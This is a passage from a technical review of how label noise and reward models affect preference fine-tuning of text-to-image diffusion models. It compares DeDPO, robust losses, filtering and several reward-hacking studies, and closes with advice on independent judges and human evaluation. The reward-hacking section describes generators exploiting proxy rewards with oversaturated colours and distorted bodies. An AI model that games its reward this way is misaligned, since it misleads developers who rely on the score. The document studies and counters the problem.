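The first sum trains on the model's label for every pair, including the pairs that people labelled. The second measures how much the loss changes on the human-labelled pairs when the human label replaces the model's. Because $\ell$ is linear in the label, the two sums amount to ordinary training with an adjusted target. For a pair without a human label, the target is simply $g$. For a human-labelled pair it is

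$$g + \frac{n_l+n_u}{n_l}\,(z - g)$$

With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, the weight in front of the bracket is 4. Suppose the model gives A a label of 0.8. If people also prefer A, the target is $0.8 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. If they prefer B, the target is $0.8 - 4 \times 0.8 = -2.4$.

Neither target is a possible probability, but the average target across all pairs is correct. Suppose the model labels a large group of similar pairs 0.8, and people prefer A in 60% of them. The human-labelled quarter has an average target of $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.4 \times (-2.4) = 0$. The other three quarters have a target of 0.8, so the whole group averages 0.6, which is the human rate. If people prefer A in only 30% of these pairs, the human-labelled quarter averages −1.2 and the whole group 0.3. The correction therefore works even when the model is wrong more often than right.

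The correction works only if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. Suppose people label only the clearest pairs in the group, and prefer A in 90% of those. The human-labelled quarter then averages 1.2 and the whole group 0.9, although the true rate is still 60%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a common way to save labelling effort, which is to have people relabel the most uncertain pairs. This may be a good way to find mistakes, but it would distort the correction unless the weights accounted for how the pairs were chosen.

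The correction also requires a labeller that hasn't learned from the same human labels. If it has memorised them, $z - g$ is zero on every human-labelled pair and the correction disappears. Qwen avoids this problem because it was trained beforehand, but the problem remains for a generator that labels its own pairs during training.

Targets above 1 or below 0 have a further weakness. The loss on such a pair has no minimum, so a generator that memorised the human-labelled pairs could keep lowering the loss without learning anything about the other pairs. The averaging helps only while the generator treats similar pairs alike.

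### How much DeDPO gained

The table gives average PickScores on the prompts of PartiPrompts, a standard test set, after training on FiFA-5K:

| Training | Human labels | Qwen labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,250 | 0 | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 0 | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding uncorrected model labels gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, both generators did about as well as they did when humans labelled every pair.

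These differences are small. Under the scaling that Yang and colleagues use to turn PickScores into probabilities, a lead of 0.20 corresponds to a 55% chance that the higher-scoring image is preferred, and a lead of 0.03 to a 51% chance. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with 15 random seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.01, so chance variation in the test images does not explain the 0.20 gap. The repeats appear to cover image generation only, in which case they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

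In some comparisons, correcting the labels gave no gain. On pairs from HPD v2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.69 with uncorrected Qwen labels and 21.66 with corrected ones. With CLIP's labels, SDXL scored 22.45 without the correction and 22.44 with it.

CLIP's labels match people half of the time, so they contain almost no information, and the best the correction can do is restore the result of using the 1,250 human labels alone. That is roughly what happened in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA-5K, DeDPO with CLIP reached 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone and almost the same as with Qwen. So some of the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 must come from something other than the quality of the automatic labels, perhaps the extra images or the heavier weight on human-labelled pairs.

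Pham and colleagues also kept the 1,250 human labels and increased the number of Qwen labels, again on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Qwen labels | DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

As the set of Qwen-labelled pairs grew, plain DPO's score improved at first, then fell below its score without any Qwen labels. DeDPO's score stayed nearly level, even though the weight on the human correction rose to about 80 in the largest set. Plain DPO's decline may not be due only to the labeller, because a larger set has to include pairs that FiFA's filter would have left out, and these are harder to label.

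The main text of the DeDPO paper reports no human study. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts from two versions of SDXL, one trained with DeDPO and the other with DPO on all 5,000 human labels. It chose the DeDPO model's images overall about 57% of the time and the DPO model's roughly 30%. This gap is hard to reconcile with the automatic scores, which were almost identical for the two models.

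The saving in this experiment was also modest. At the 5 to 15 cents per judgement estimated earlier, 1,250 human labels would cost $63 to $188 and 5,000 would cost $250 to $750. The method would save much more on a set of 100,000 pairs.

### Losses that assume an error rate

Other corrections need no human sample but require an assumption about how often labels are wrong. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

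$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(x^w, x^l) + \varepsilon\,L(x^l, x^w)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target for the labelled winner is 0.8 instead of 1. This keeps the generator from becoming too sure of any single label, but it doesn't undo the errors. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it when the error rate is known and gives the formula:

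$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(x^w, x^l) - \varepsilon\,L(x^l, x^w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets become 1.33 for the labelled winner and −0.33 for the loser. They average to the correct value in the same way as DeDPO's, provided that 20% of labels are wrong for every kind of pair.

The difference shows when that assumption fails. This table gives the average target for the better image on pairs where people are unanimous, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2 throughout:

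| Loss | 20% of labels wrong | 70% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Label smoothing | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Robust DPO | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| DeDPO, with enough human labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust DPO fully corrects for random label flips on average, but it strengthens any preference that the labeller systematically reverses. Label smoothing weakens the effect of both errors. Neither method uses information about which kinds of pair the labeller gets wrong.

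Pham and colleagues tested label smoothing and two other losses on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error around a fixed margin. The other was a distributionally robust loss, which prepares for the worst case among plausible versions of the data. They used Qwen's labels in one set of runs and human labels with 20% random flips in the other:

| Loss | Qwen labels | 20% random flips |
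|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Distributionally robust loss | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

All three robust losses beat plain DPO on randomly flipped labels but did worse than it on Qwen's labels. This fits the argument that these losses suit random errors better than systematic ones. However, only DeDPO with Qwen's labels beat the 21.76 that plain DPO reached with 1,250 human labels alone.

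Plain DPO also did better with Qwen's labels than with randomly flipped ones, although both sets disagreed with people on about a fifth of pairs. Systematic errors therefore did less harm than random ones, at least by PickScore. Qwen's mistakes probably fell mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong image matters little, whereas random flips affected obvious pairs as often as close ones. Some of Qwen's disagreements with people may not have been mistakes. In the paper's examples, Qwen tended to choose the image that followed the requested artistic style, while people chose the more photorealistic one even when it ignored part of the prompt.

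Robust DPO helped only a little on ordinary human labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 without flipping any labels, robust DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.20 and SDXL's from 0.87 to 0.93.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive-DPO, estimates during training which labels are doubtful. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn the pattern in most of the labels before they memorise the exceptions. The program keeps running averages of earlier versions of the generator and compares their implied predictions with each label. A pair gets a high doubt score $u$ if the predictions contradict its label and vary between versions. Its weight in the loss is

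$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k u}$$

With $k = 10$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with a doubt score of 0.1 counts half as much as one with a score of zero. The loss also uses a wider margin for pairs with low doubt scores.

With 20% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.34, compared with 0.00 for plain DPO. On the original labels, it reached 0.43, compared with 0.16. The gain depends on the weighting curve, as a different curve scored 0.07 on the original labels, worse than plain DPO. All of these results come from scoring models.

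The method would not catch a systematic error that affects most pairs of one kind. If 70% of the labels on muted images are wrong, the generator learns the wrong preference first, and the correct labels then look like the exceptions. The method also treats unusual taste as error. For one Pick-a-Pic pair, 18 of 25 people preferred the image on the left, but the dataset's label favours the one on the right, which the person who chose it may have liked better.

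A simpler option is to replace each human label with a majority vote of that label and four scoring models, as Zhang and colleagues did. Plain DPO on these labels raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32. They tested the model with the same four scorers, so part of the gain may reflect the scorers' shared preferences.

Labels can also be probabilities, to reflect uncertainty about which image is better. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces each win or loss with a probability calculated from PickScore. Yang and colleagues tested a similar loss, in which PickScores of 0.22 for the image people chose and 0.21 for the one they rejected give a target of 73%. If the rejected image has the higher PickScore, the target falls below 50% and training favours that image instead. Newer work on language models estimates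 during training how likely each label is to be backwards. One example, RE-PO, as described in *PLC-DPO* (2026), trains on both directions in proportion to that estimate.

### Dropping pairs

The most drastic correction is to leave doubtful pairs out. FiFA, Yang and colleagues' filtering method, ranks pairs by the sum of three terms:

- The gap between the two images' PickScores, or their HPS v2 scores when the pairs come from HPD v2.
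- A rating of the prompt by GPT-3.5, which penalises typing errors, trivial prompts and harmful content.
- A measure of how different the prompt is from the others in the dataset.

Training on 5,000 pairs selected from Pick-a-Pic v2's 850,000 (about 0.6%) raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts from 20.82 to 21.64, while training on the full dataset raised it to 21.19. For SDXL, the difference in PickScore between the subset and the full dataset was negligible (22.76 against 22.73), but training on the subset took 18 hours of processor time instead of 1,760.

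FiFA used PickScore both to select the pairs and to measure the result, so the human evaluation is better evidence. Three annotators per prompt compared SDXL images for 400 prompts. In overall preference, they chose the FiFA model's images 54.8% of the time and those of the model trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time. The full-dataset model was an existing release with different training settings, which may account for some of the lead. The result also shows that people can see a clear difference between models with almost equal PickScores.

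Choosing the right pairs mattered more than having fewer of them. A random selection did worse than FiFA, and pairs with small gaps did worst. Performance also fell when the filter kept more than 5,000 pairs. FiFA's other two terms prevent the side effects of selecting by the gap alone, which lowered the average prompt rating from 6.8 to 5.7 out of 10 and reduced the variety of the prompts. Harmful prompts matter even when the labels are right. A generator trained on the full dataset produced far more sexual or otherwise harmful images for prompts such as "a woman standing", while the FiFA version produced fewer than the untuned model.

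FiFA's filter uses the size of the PickScore gap and ignores its direction, so a pair in which the human label contradicts PickScore by a wide margin ranks as highly as one in which they agree. The filter therefore removes close calls but not obvious mistakes. Filtering has a different problem when the same reward model supplies both the labels and the scores. The two always agree, and the widest gaps may be the ones where the model's biases are strongest.

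*OSPO* filters by the content of the images instead. It discards a pair if the preferred image scores below 0.6 on the questions drawn from the prompt, or if the rejected image passes every question. If no pair for a prompt survives, it discards the prompt too. This removes pairs in which, judged by these questions, both images are bad or the rejected image has no faults.

Researchers who work on language models disagree about whether to remove close pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, arguing that DPO learns most from examples that are hard for the model. Their models, trained on 10% of the data, beat those trained on the full datasets in more than two thirds of cases. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also defends close pairs, but acknowledges that they are more likely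 to have wrong labels.

FiFA measures the gap between two images with a separate reward model, whereas Qi and colleagues measure how strongly a previously tuned language model favours the labelled winner. They also rank negative gaps first, so they start by keeping the pairs where that model contradicts the label. Those pairs may be the most instructive examples when the labels have been carefully checked, but with automatic labels many of them would be the labeller's mistakes.

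## Reward hacking and the problem of checking results

A labeller's bias can do more damage when training keeps generating new images for the labeller to score. Suppose a reward model mostly measures how well an image is drawn but also gives extra points for vivid colours. In the first round, the highest-scoring images are better drawn and slightly more vivid, and training makes both features more common. The next batch is therefore more vivid, and the most vivid images in it again get extra points. As the generator improves, better drawing gets harder to achieve while stronger colours remain easy, so colour makes up a growing share of the gain in score.

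The invented figures below show this process over four rounds. The reward is drawing plus vividness. People's rating is drawing minus half the square of vividness, so a little extra vividness barely lowers the rating but a lot lowers it sharply.

| Round | Drawing | Vividness | Reward | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
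| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 11.5 | −0.5 |

Vividness accounts for a fifth of the increase in reward in round 1 and two thirds in round 4. The reward rises throughout, but people like the images best after round 2, and by round 4 they prefer the originals. This is reward hacking, and a developer who tracks only the reward will not notice it.

### Fixed pairs and fresh images

Training once on a fixed set of pairs limits reward hacking. If no image in the set has a vividness above 2, the labels can't favour a 4 over a 3. The labeller's bias still affects the labels, and DPO may push the generator somewhat past the images it learned from, but no later round reinforces that shift. A developer loses this protection by generating new pairs with the tuned model, labelling them with the same reward model and running DPO again.

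In self-labelling, the images stay the same, but the labels change during training because they come from the generator's own denoising errors. A mistaken preference in the generator can therefore produce labels that strengthen it. To reduce this risk, Pham and colleagues take the label from copies of the images with a different amount of noise than the copies used for training, and they ignore pairs on which the generator's prediction is close to 50:50. They also report that the method works without the different noise levels.

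Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) described the problem early on in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, calling it reward overoptimization, and showed that it can occur without training. They generated 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and kept the highest-scoring one. When they scored images with BLIP-2, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more images that score well for the wrong reason.

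Their remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's score for its own prompt $c$ with its scores for similar prompts $c_j$ that ask for something else. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". The new score is

$$\tilde r(c, x) = \frac{e^{r(c,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c,x)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much a given difference counts. Suppose one image scores 1.0 for "two dogs" and 0.9 for "three dogs", and another scores 0.8 and 0.2. The first has the higher raw score, but the reward model can barely tell which prompt it belongs to. With $\tau = 0.1$ and only these two prompts, the new scores are 0.73 and 0.998, so the second image wins. A bonus for vivid colours that is the same under every prompt cancels out of the fraction.

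Kim and colleagues tested TextNorm on 27,500 images, each marked by three annotators as matching its prompt or not. For prompts that asked for a number of objects, a matching image outscored a non-matching one about 73% of the time with PickScore and 81% with TextNorm, which combined PickScore and ImageReward. They chose TextNorm's settings using the same annotations, so their human evaluation of the tuned generators is better evidence of how well the method works.

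That evaluation covered both kinds of training. One fine-tuned the generator on a fixed set, made by generating 100 images per prompt and keeping the ten with the highest scores. The other used reinforcement learning on freshly generated images. Three annotators then compared 60 sets of four images. With the fixed set, TextNorm won on matching the prompt about twice as often as it lost, and image quality was about the same. With fresh images, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but image quality fell.

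Kim and colleagues suspect that quality suffered because the annotations used to tune TextNorm were mainly about matching the prompt. Quality may also have suffered because the formula cancels out a general preference for well-made images, just as it cancels out the bonus for vivid colours. The result fits the idea that fresh images let training exploit a reward more fully, though the reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 30 times as high.

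### How different rewards distort the images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of damage each reward causes. They tuned two sizes of Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using one reward at a time, and tracked eight automatic scores during training.

Training on HPS v2, which represented rewards for looks and human preference, raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for getting the right objects in the right places. It also produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The smaller model's scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200.

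The rewards for matching the prompt came from the object detector Grounding DINO and from a multimodal model trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. Both led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. The objects were correct more often, but the images became less varied and less realistic, and their aesthetic scores fell.

Combining HPS v2 with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains. Each reward partly makes up for the other's weakness, since the detector penalises missing objects and HPS v2 penalises drab scenes. The colours were still too strong because training continued to favour gains in HPS v2. The combination also did not fix distorted objects and bodies, which neither reward measures. Under every reward, the models produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

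To test whether existing rewards detect such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had a visible defect. HPS v2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the prompt-matching model did so in 149. ImageReward was the most accurate existing reward, at 68%, counting each tie as half correct.

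Their own addition, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The researchers didn't retrain Qwen. Instead, a program improved the question using about 200 labelled images:

1. It tried the current wording on the images and collected the mistakes.
2. A language model explained what had gone wrong and rewrote the question.
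3. The program kept the versions that best separated clean images from defective ones, and repeated the process.

The question was originally a single sentence. The final version lists defects to look for, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward ranked the clean image above the defective one in 161 of the 202 pairs and below it in 39. Its accuracy on new images may be lower if any of the test images were also used to develop the question.

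The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards and repeated the training. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. These are the ratings for the larger model, Janus-Pro-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS v2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
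| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPS v2 and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS v2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS v2 alone made the images more attractive but less realistic, as one would expect from reward hacking. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but also reduced the gain in aesthetics, partly because the colours became less saturated. Combining HPS v2 with the detector raised all three ratings, even without ArtifactReward.

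Reward hacking did less harm in the smaller model. Its images had the same kinds of defect, but every reward raised all three of its ratings above those of the untuned model. A generator can therefore exploit its reward and still improve overall, particularly when it starts out weak.

GPT-4o was neither a reward nor the model behind ArtifactReward, so it is a reasonably independent judge. But it performed close to chance when Parthasarathy and colleagues tested models on distorted bodies, so people might rate the remaining defects more harshly than it did. The image model could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward if training continued for long enough, since ArtifactReward still prefers some defective images.

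### A separate ceiling for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace reward hacking to two causes, one of which is that prompts differ in how high a good image can score. For example, the best acceptable picture of a grey stone might score 0.6 and the best picture of a carnival 0.9. If training pushes both towards 0.9, the stone picture can reach that score only by changing in a way people would reject, such as making the stone garish. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed between prompts.

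The paper describes the usual training loss as a constant target minus the weighted rewards, and attributes reward hacking to using the same target for every prompt. Taken literally, this can't be the cause, because a constant doesn't affect the direction of training. The underlying problem is that the loss keeps falling as scores rise, even after a prompt has reached its ceiling.

The second cause is weak reward models. When Ba and colleagues tested reward models against human choices, CLIP was right 60% of the time and HPS v2 73%, compared with 88% for ICT and HP. Several of the same researchers developed ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets, which may favour those two models. When the team tuned a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but its HP score fell by 4.4%.

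Their remedy first estimates how high the generator can score on each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and all the reward models score them. The program keeps every image that no other image beats, and these form the Pareto frontier. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. With two rewards, images scoring (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.8) would all stay, while one scoring (0.5, 0.5) would be dropped because the second image beats it.

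During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the frontier so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Training then reduces that distance. Once an image's scores reach the frontier, raising them further brings no benefit. The targets are scores that the untuned generator's own images have achieved.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares current images with examples of each reward model's failures. HPS v2, for example, tends to cause oversaturated colours and vertical stripes. If GPT-4o finds these failures, the program removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the main run, the program removed HPS v2 at step 200. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

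When only the ICT and HP rewards remain, the method switches to moving targets, which are better-scoring images from the current batch. This allows more improvement but removes the fixed ceiling, so the result again depends on how reliable these two rewards are.

Ba and colleagues measure success by the share of images that beat the untuned model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on several rewards at once. Their method reached 48.0% on ICT and HP together, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative, training on HP alone. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, 25% of images would improve on both. Requiring several scores to rise together makes it harder for one inflated score to hide damage elsewhere. But the method was also trained on ICT and HP, so this measure can't reveal a weakness they share.

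The human evaluation is more informative. Ten annotators compared images for prompts from DiffusionDB, in random order. They preferred the method's images to the untuned model's 76% of the time, to those from a weighted mix of four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from HP alone 61% of the time. The study had 300 prompts, but the published win rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, so each probably rests on about 93 judgements. With so few, chance alone typically moves a win rate by five points.

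### When the labeller also marks the test

A similar overlap affects several automatic labelling methods. If the same scorer labels the training pairs and measures the result, a higher score may mean that the images are better or only that they suit the scorer. The overlap can also be indirect, as when one reward model labels the pairs and another measures the result, but both were trained on the same human choices.

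Karthik and colleagues used VQAScore both as one of Syn-Pic's five labellers and as a test of prompt-following. SDXL's score on this test rose from 84.33 to 87.52 after RankDPO. Their other results suggest that the overlap mattered little, since SDXL trained with DPO scored 86.22 using labels from HPS v2.1 alone and 86.27 using all five labellers.

Other models score DPG-Bench's questions and GenEval, so the gains there are more independent. SDXL also improved on T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects and attributes. Its colour score rose from 58.79 to 72.33, but a BLIP model answers the colour questions, and ImageReward, another of Syn-Pic's labellers, was built on BLIP. The spatial relations score, which uses an object detector instead, rose only from 21.31 to 24.53.

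Syn-Pic's user study on 450 prompts used no automatic scorers. Participants weighed prompt-following and visual quality together, so their preference for RankDPO's images is good evidence that the method as a whole works, at least for long prompts.

VisionPrefer's human study used reward models to preselect three of 64 images, which hides how often a generator fails. Even if only one image in five were free of defects, 64 attempts would almost certainly include three good ones, and a competent reward model would find them. The appendix to the earlier version by Wu and colleagues adds more human preference studies and two more benchmarks, but these don't show how often the generator fails if the images are still preselected.

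All the generators went through the same selection, so the near-tie between VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic is still informative about their best images. The selection doesn't affect VP-Score's accuracy in predicting human choices or the reduction in unsafe images.

DeDPO's overlap is less obvious. PickScore helped select the main training pairs and was then used to measure the results. This may have inflated the scores, but DeDPO and ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs, so the overlap doesn't explain why the correction helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which didn't supply the labels, also favoured DeDPO. But both measures are automatic, so they can't establish that people would find 1,250 human labels with the correction as good as 5,000 human labels.

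### A sound check

A developer should set aside at least one judge before training begins and not use it to supply labels or rewards. Ideally, it should have a different base model and training data from the judges that do supply them. Scoring images with it every few hundred steps can reveal hacking early. If the reward keeps rising while the separate judge's score falls, training has probably gone too far. In the example with vivid colours, a judge whose scores matched people's preferences would have scored round 2 highest. Kim and colleagues chose which version of each generator to keep by the reward used in training, a method that would have selected round 4 in this example.

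People should make the final comparison. For each new prompt, they should see one image from each generator, in random order and without knowing which generator made which. It is worthwhile to ask about prompt-following and image quality separately, because Kim and colleagues found that one can improve while the other gets worse. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split takes about 800 comparisons, preferably on different prompts.

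The developer should use the first images each generator produces, with the starting noise fixed in advance. If the product will generate several images and show users the best, the developer can test that separately, using the same number of attempts for each generator.

Comparing single images doesn't measure diversity. A generator that answers every request for a dog with the same attractive golden retriever could win most comparisons. To detect this, the developer can generate perhaps eight images per prompt before and after tuning, and measure how much the images in each set differ from one another, using an image-recognition model that wasn't used for the labelling. Some loss of variety is harmless if the images that disappeared were failures, so people should also look at a sample of the sets.

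Defects need to be counted separately, because a viewer may overlook an extra finger in an attractive picture. People can mark visible errors in a few hundred unselected images from each generator. A model such as ArtifactReward can then extend the count to thousands more images, if it was not used as a reward in training and its output agrees well enough with the human marks.
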